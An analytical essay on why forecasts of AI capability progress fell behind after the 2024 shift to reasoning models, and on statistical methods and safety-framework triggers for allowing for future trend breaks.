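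### What a crowd made of the same evidence

People who used their judgement did better on some of these questions. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the best scores at the end of the year. Epoch AI reports that the median prediction for RE-Bench was 1.1, close to the actual 1.13 and far above the trend forecast of 0.73. The median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median prediction of 88% for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The prediction for OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, was too low, at 60% compared with the best model's 72.6%.

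Many of the survey's forecasters could take the new training into account. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, and its results raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. Some respondents with high RE-Bench forecasts argued that its tasks suited reasoning models. So within months of the shift, a group of informed people could estimate fairly well how much it would add in a year. But they were not typical forecasters. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

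Their largest error was again on Cybench, where their median forecast was 62% and the best model scored 82%. Some of them thought that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. The organisers had also given them an outdated best score of 35%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1. If respondents had expected the same improvement from 45%, measured on a logistic scale, their median would have been about 71%, so the outdated score would account for nearly half of the error.

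The survey also asked about OpenAI's risk ratings, which are closer to the thresholds that matter for safety. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cyber rating would rise from Low to Medium in 2025, and 65% for autonomy. Both rose. The median chance of a rise from Medium to High for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was only 30%, and that rating rose too. A 30% event happening is not very surprising, but many respondents had argued that models would not give non-experts meaningful help, and they had not allowed enough for a company raising its rating as a precaution.

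### Which forecasters were too slow

The faster trend continued through 2026, and most forecasts fell further behind. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The progress they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

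| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd, August 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, 2025 | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most of an expert and public panel | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
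| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a major open mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The table makes forecasters look worse than a complete record would. Several of the measures rose for the same reason, so the forecasts that missed them aren't independent failures. Todd did better on the time horizon, predicting six hours by the end of 2026. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

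The ranking of the groups fits the objection about secrecy, because company leaders see results before anyone else. But leaders also have a commercial reason to predict fast progress, and people who always predict fast progress will look accurate whenever progress is fast. Todd's 18 months therefore can't be used to distinguish inside knowledge from habitual optimism. Telling the two apart would require a period in which progress slowed, to check whether leaders had predicted the slowdown.

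Todd attributes his own errors to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or progress would return to the old rate. He often predicted something halfway between the two, which was reasonable given the evidence at the time. On the ECI, the old rate was about 6 points a year and the new one about 14, so the halfway forecast was about 10. That forecast keeps the worst possible error small, but it is about 4 points a year too low if the fast trend continues and about 4 points a year too high if progress returns to the old rate.

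He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark looks small, but on a logistic curve it is nearly as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who counted percentage points missed early signs of progress on the hardest tests. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards. Other forecasters adjusted later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that by spring 2026, more than a year and a half after o1-preview, both groups expected AI to have a greater impact than they had the previous summer.

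## How trend models can allow for future breaks

Most of the forecasts that fell behind assumed progress would continue at close to its old rate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and so cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. For example, Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend by three years, to October 2028, and got a time horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). They warned that this approach does not account for what drives the trend.

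Forecasters can allow for breaks in a trend by reacting quickly to new results, fitting a curve that accelerates, modelling the inputs to progress, or giving a future break its own probability. Only the last method assigns a probability to a change that has not yet shown up in the data.

### Reacting quickly to new results

*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) describes two simple ways economists can repair a forecast after a break. With intercept correction, the forecaster adds the latest error to every later forecast, which moves the line up or down but keeps its slope. With differencing, the forecaster predicts the next change from the most recent one. Castle and colleagues compare such methods to insurance. The methods stop a forecast from missing in the same direction for years, but the errors scatter more widely.

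Epoch AI's fitted lines for the ECI indicate roughly what these methods would have predicted in September 2024. The old line rose by 6 points a year, and the first reasoning models were 4.7 points above it. By June 2026, the line for reasoning models had risen another 24 points.

| Method, applied in September 2024 | Predicted rise by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Old slope, starting 4.7 points higher | 11 points |
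| Average pace of the previous 24 months | 15 points |
| Average pace of the previous 12 months | 19 points |
| Average pace of the previous 6 months | 27 points |
| Average pace of the previous 3 months | 43 points |

The six-month window comes closest, but only by luck. Each window ends with the same 4.7-point jump, which produces a steeper slope when the window is shorter. If the first reasoning models had brought only a one-time gain, the short windows would have been badly wrong.

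Forecasters might instead wait and fit a line only to results from after the break. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that this is often a mistake. Older data bias the forecast but make it less noisy, so including them is worthwhile when the break is small or recent. The paper suggests using at least two or three observations for each number the analyst estimates. A straight line has two such numbers, so it needs four to six models. If a new frontier model arrives every two months, collecting them takes six to ten months.

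Suppose the true slope has risen from 6 to 14 points a year, and scores scatter around the trend by 2 points. Four months after the break, a line fitted only to the three new models has a typical slope error of 8.5 points a year. Keeping the old slope gives an error of 8, while averaging the two slopes gives a typical error of 5.8. Todd's halfway forecasts in 2025 were reasonable for the same reason.

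The best mixture depends on the size of the break, which nobody knows at that stage. Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast combination across estimation windows*, avoid the problem by averaging forecasts from windows of several lengths. In their analysis, the averaged forecast beats the forecast from any single window for all but the smallest breaks.

A controlled test in *SynForecast* (2026) shows that how well a method handles a sudden jump depends on how much history it uses. The researchers generated sets of 300 artificial monthly series, then made a copy of each with one sudden jump. For a neural network given only the last 18 months of data, older jumps hardly affected the forecasts, but a jump within those 18 months badly disturbed them. A smoothing method fitted to the whole history handled a jump six months before the forecast far better. Those series had 144 observations each, many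 more than any series of frontier AI models, and the test did not cover changes in slope.

Trends fitted to short windows are also sensitive to changes in the test. The larger task suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 but not since 2019. A forecaster who used only recent data would therefore have recorded faster progress, even though the models were the same.

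### Fitting a curve that accelerates

A curve whose slope keeps rising needs no break date. Epoch AI tried several, including a quadratic curve and a hyperbolic one:

y = a + b/(t₀ − t)

As the date t approaches t₀, the bottom of the fraction shrinks towards zero and the score y grows without limit.

A quadratic curve would have been little help in early 2024. The record ECI score had barely moved in the year after GPT-4, so the data showed no acceleration. Epoch AI does not let its quadratic curve bend downwards, so the fit to such data would probably have been a straight line.

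Accelerating curves fit well once progress has sped up, but they become unstable when a forecaster extends them. Suppose a time horizon takes four months to double, and each later doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into a finite period, so the curve would reach an infinite time horizon by a specific date.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Time for the first four doublings | Time until the horizon is infinite |
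|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.8 months | 80 months |
| 10% | 13.8 months | 40 months |
| 15% | 12.7 months | 27 months |

After four doublings the three paths differ by about two months, which measurement error could easily hide, but the dates when they reach an infinite horizon differ by more than four years.

Forecasters usually justify an accelerating curve by arguing that AI will speed up AI research. Their forecasts are sensitive to the size of that effect. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in large part because it assumed smaller research speed-ups before that point. Eleven months later, METR judged that AI assistance explained most of the acceleration at Anthropic. Past scores alone can't show whether an accelerating curve's assumption about this effect is right.

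### Modelling the inputs

Another approach is to forecast the causes of progress and derive capability from them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two assumptions. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and developers improve the algorithms by spending compute on experiments. Since horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates, they derive a simple rule:

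future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute grows half as fast, the logarithm of the time horizon also grows half as fast. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training method stays nearly the same. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, although it levelled off somewhat among the largest models.

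This rule would have missed the 2024 break. Training compute kept growing at about the same rate, so the rule would still have predicted a doubling every seven months. It has no separate term for reinforcement learning, and its compute figures leave out inference.

A forecaster could add both to the formula for a model's ability:

θ = k log F + m log R + n log I + q

Here F is pretraining compute, R is reinforcement learning compute, I is inference compute per task, and q is everything else. The numbers k, m and n are the gains from increasing each input.

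OpenAI's charts of o1's AIME scores give rough values of m and n for competition mathematics. On a logistic scale, scores rose by about 0.7 units for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute and 1.4 units for each tenfold increase in inference compute. The later chart for o1 and o3 implies about 0.76 units for reinforcement learning. A forecaster with the right figure for compute could therefore have predicted the gain from reinforcement learning quite well in September 2024.

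Outsiders rarely have that figure, and the values for AIME may be wrong for hacking or biology. A more serious weakness is that the forecaster has to know which inputs to include. A version of the formula from early 2023 would probably have left out R and I, and today's version leaves out any new input that becomes important later. The effect of a missing input ends up in q, which the forecaster must extend as a trend, again assuming that the trend is stable.

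### Giving a break its own probability

Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, treated an economy's growth as subject to occasional sudden shifts that the analyst cannot observe directly. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, illustrates the method with two regimes, expansion and recession, each with its own average growth rate and a fixed chance of switching to the other. In the American data, an expansion continued into the next quarter 95% of the time. It therefore had a 5% chance of ending each quarter and would last 20 quarters, or five years, on average.

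The same idea works for a time horizon. Suppose a dangerous capability threshold is four doublings away and each doubling takes seven months, so the plain trend reaches it in 28 months. Now suppose a new training method could arrive at any time, at an average rate of 0.3 a year, and would cut the doubling time to three months.

If the switch comes after T months, the horizon has already completed T/7 doublings. The remaining 4 − T/7 take three months each, so the total wait is:

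T + 3 × (4 − T/7) = 12 + 4T/7 months

The wait is 18 months or less if T is at most 10.5 months. The chance of a switch by then is:

1 − e^(−0.3 × 10.5/12) = 23%

The plain trend gives no chance of a crossing that early. The table repeats the calculation for other rates, and its last column gives the date by which there is a one-in-ten chance that a model has crossed the threshold.

| Switches per year | Chance of crossing within 18 months | Within 24 months | One-in-ten date |
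|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 16% | 19 months |
| 0.3 | 23% | 41% | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 35% | 58% | 13 months |
| 1 | 58% | 83% | 13 months |

At a rate of 0.3, the median wait is still almost 28 months. Allowing for a break would therefore barely change a forecast that reported only the median, although the early dates matter most for preparing safeguards.

With this method, a forecaster in September 2024 would have put the chance of four doublings by March 2026 at 23%. At the rates METR later estimated, four doublings took 12 to 17 months. The forecaster would not have predicted the break but would have considered the actual outcome quite possible.

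The result depends as much on the size of the break as on how often breaks occur. If the new method cut the doubling time to four months instead of three, the chance of a crossing within 18 months would fall from 23% to 11%. With a five-month doubling time, the chance would be zero, because four doublings would take 20 months even if the switch happened immediately. If doubling times of two, three, four and five months are equally likely after a switch, the chance is about 16%.

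The calculation also assumes that the switch has not yet happened. Hamilton's method instead uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of each regime from the data. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the fast regime has already begun. Over the next seven months, the slow regime predicts one doubling of the horizon and the fast regime predicts 2.3. The horizon then doubles twice. If results typically differ from the prediction by 0.7 of a doubling, this outcome is about 2.5 times as likely under the fast regime. The probability that the fast regime has begun rises to 22%, and a second result like this would raise it to 41%. The forecaster can weight the two forecasts by these probabilities without declaring that a break has occurred.

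### What one or two breaks reveal about the rate

Hamilton could estimate his switching rates because the United States has had about a dozen recessions since the Second World War. AI forecasters have one clear break, in 2024, and perhaps a second if the faster pace that METR found at Anthropic from late 2025 has a separate cause.

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, developed a method for series with few breaks. Hamilton's model suits an economy that moves back and forth between the same states, but their method allows each break to start a regime not yet seen in the data, which is closer to a new way of training AI. The method draws the new slope from a distribution based on earlier regimes, then averages over the possible dates and sizes of future breaks. It forecast US Treasury bill rates better than alternatives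 that ignored breaks, especially far ahead.

Their formula also shows how a forecaster's first guess about the rate combines with the record. After a regime that lasted n months and then ended, the estimated chance of a break in any month is:

(b + 1) / (a + b + n + 1)

The numbers a and b set the first guess for the monthly chance of a break, which is b/(a + b). The old time-horizon trend lasted about 67 months, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to o1-preview in September 2024. The table starts from three guesses, each with b set to 1, which gives the guess as much weight as one observed break. The last column uses the earlier example of a switch to three-month doublings.

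| First guess, breaks per year | Estimate after one break in 67 months | Chance of crossing within 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 22% |

Evidence from a single break thus narrows a tenfold disagreement to about twofold. But each estimate is the average of a wide range. Without a first guess, one break in the eight years since GPT-2 is compatible with rates from about 0.006 to 0.6 a year (90% interval). The chance of an early crossing therefore ranges from less than 1% to about 40%. If there were two breaks, the range is 4% to 50%.

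Forecasters can use other evidence to narrow this range. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues had already listed several partly successful methods for turning inference compute into better answers. These methods justified assuming a higher rate than five years without a clear break would suggest. Forecasters today could similarly look at methods that work in small experiments but have not yet reached frontier models. The rate would still be a judgement, so a forecast should give results for several values.

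### Slowdowns are breaks too

The calculation so far allows only for faster progress, so it never forecasts reaching the threshold later than the plain trend does, at 28 months. Suppose slowdowns can also occur, at a rate of 0.15 a year, and that a slowdown lengthens the doubling time from seven months to 14. The first change, whether a speedup or a slowdown, lasts until the threshold is reached.

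| | Only speed-ups possible | Slowdowns possible too |
|---|---|---|
| One-in-ten early date | 14 months | 14 months |
| One-in-ten late date | 28 months | 46 months |
| Chance of crossing within 18 months | 23% | 22% |
| Chance of waiting more than 36 months | 0% | 18% |

The early end of the forecast hardly changes, while the late end moves a year and a half later. A decision-maker preparing for an early crossing therefore gains little time from the possibility of a slowdown. If progress stopped completely instead of slowing, there would be a 22% chance that no model would cross the threshold unless progress later resumed.

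Progress can slow without a setback, simply because no new method arrives to replace one that has matured. In a simplified model, Ge and colleagues multiply S-curves together, one for each technology. When three technologies are in their early phase, the logarithm of capability rises three times as fast as it would with one. Each time a technology matures, the slope falls by about a third of its original value. If this model is right, forecasters should expect a slowdown after every speed-up rather than treat the two as unrelated.

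Limits on compute are another possible cause. Whitfill and colleagues applied their rule to OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. A time horizon of one month at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because that milestone is further away, so more of the wait falls in the slow period. These delays depend on the assumption that compute for experiments, not labour, limits research. If AI systems can do enough of the research to speed it up without extra compute, the delays would shrink and might disappear.

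AI models also have trouble forecasting fast growth that may reverse. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) tested language models on two kinds of artificial series. One imitated an epidemic that grew exponentially until an intervention reversed it, and the other grew linearly with similar drops. Models with higher ECI scores did better on the linear series but worse on the epidemics, because they detected the exponential growth and extended it more aggressively. The top of their predicted range moved up, but the bottom did not move. An analyst who uses such models to forecast AI progress should therefore estimate the chance of a slowdown separately.

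### Early signs that need no long series

Forecasters can also look for direct evidence of what the next models will do. Some skills stay near the level of guessing as models grow, then start to improve at a certain point. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict that point by fine-tuning models that had not yet reached it, which means training them further on examples of one task.

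Fine-tuned models began to improve at an earlier stage than models that saw only a few examples in a prompt, and more fine-tuning data moved the point earlier still. Snell and colleagues describe the pattern with an "emergence law":

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E is the pretraining loss (the model's error in predicting text) at which the skill appears. The analyst estimates k, α and C from models fine-tuned on different amounts of data, then extends the curve back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

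Snell and colleagues used intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at stages of one training run, to get enough data without training many models from scratch. With checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, they made close predictions of when models of up to 13 billion parameters would start to improve on each of four benchmarks.

The method worked about a factor of four ahead in training compute on two of the benchmarks, and about a factor of two ahead on the other two. Frontier training compute has grown roughly fourfold a year, so these leads correspond to about 12 months and six months of notice.

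The researchers also tried a harder programming benchmark, APPS. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. The researchers predicted that improvement would begin at about 325 billion parameters, but they had no larger model to check this with.

The emergence law assumes that later models will differ mainly in size and amount of training data. Snell and colleagues warn that the law may fail for models trained in other ways, so it could not have predicted when the 2024 training shift would happen. They also doubt that fine-tuning on one task would reveal agent skills that require combining many others.

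The test is still useful without the formula. A developer can train a copy of its current model on tasks close to a dangerous one and measure how well the copy performs. By 2023, training models on their own checked solutions had produced large gains in programming, an early sign of the gains reinforcement learning would bring. The copy may be dangerous, so the developer has to secure it like the models it is worried about.

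Larger token budgets can give a similar preview, as Lyptus's retest of GPT-5.3 Codex suggests. If costs keep falling five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, running some tests at ten times the usual budget should show evaluators what the usual budget will buy in roughly 12 to 17 months. They may still miss a new method that lets models use tokens productively where older models could not, as happened in 2024.

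Testing checkpoints from a developer's main training run can shorten the delay further. Regular tests during training would give forecasters more than one result per released model, as AISI had when it tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

### Acting before the date is known

Decision-makers who cannot predict when the next break will happen can still decide in advance how much warning to require. Suppose safeguards take six months to build and a developer tests its models every three months. In the worst case, a model passes the warning level just after a test, and the developer does not find out until the next test three months later. The warning level must therefore be at least nine months of progress below the threshold. The table applies this calculation to a threshold of 167 hours, a month of human work.

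| Doubling time | Safety margin | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 doublings | 68 hours |
| 3 months | 3 doublings | 21 hours |

If a developer set its trigger at 68 hours and time horizons then doubled every three months, it would have less than four months between the trigger and the threshold. A trigger is also useful only if tests are reliable at that level. METR's current tasks are unreliable above 16 hours, so they could not confirm that a model had reached either trigger.

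Tests scheduled by total training compute can miss large changes in how a model is trained. Many rules use training compute to decide which models need closer scrutiny. Caputo notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and argues that this cutoff may miss the real source of a reasoning model's abilities. In Ord's example, reinforcement learning compute could grow a hundredfold while total training compute only doubled. A developer that retested only after total compute had quadrupled would run no tests during that growth.

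Some safety frameworks therefore also schedule tests by elapsed time. Anthropic's 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic lengthened its interval to six months in October 2024, a month after OpenAI released o1-preview. If a time horizon doubles every three months, it quadruples over that six-month interval.

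The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* now combines several of these ideas. It requires signatories to run lighter tests at set trigger points, based for example on elapsed time, training compute or inference compute. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also add a safety margin that allows for capabilities improving after the assessment. Each developer chooses the size of its margin. Anthropic's current threshold for faster AI research is a similar trigger, and it covers expected as well as observed speed-ups.

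Early triggers produce more false alarms. If the doubling time stays at seven months, a trigger three doublings below the threshold gives 21 months of notice when nine would be enough. The developer then has safeguards in place for up to a year before they are needed. It may delay a useful product or refuse legitimate requests from biologists and security researchers. Repeated early warnings can also make staff and regulators less willing to act on the next one.

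Whether to prepare early depends on how the burden of doing so compares with the harm of being late. If the harm would be ten times the burden, early preparation is worthwhile when the chance of an early crossing is above 10%. In the worked example, the chance is above 10% at every rate in the table except 0.1 a year, so the decision does not require a precise rate. If the harm would be only two and a half times the burden, the chance must exceed 40%, and the decision depends on the uncertain rate.

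Developers can reduce the harm from false alarms by matching each response to the strength of the evidence. Extra tests and detailed plans for safeguards take little enough effort to start on a weak signal. A pause in development is much more disruptive, so a developer could reserve it for a model that has come close to the threshold in tests with strong elicitation.
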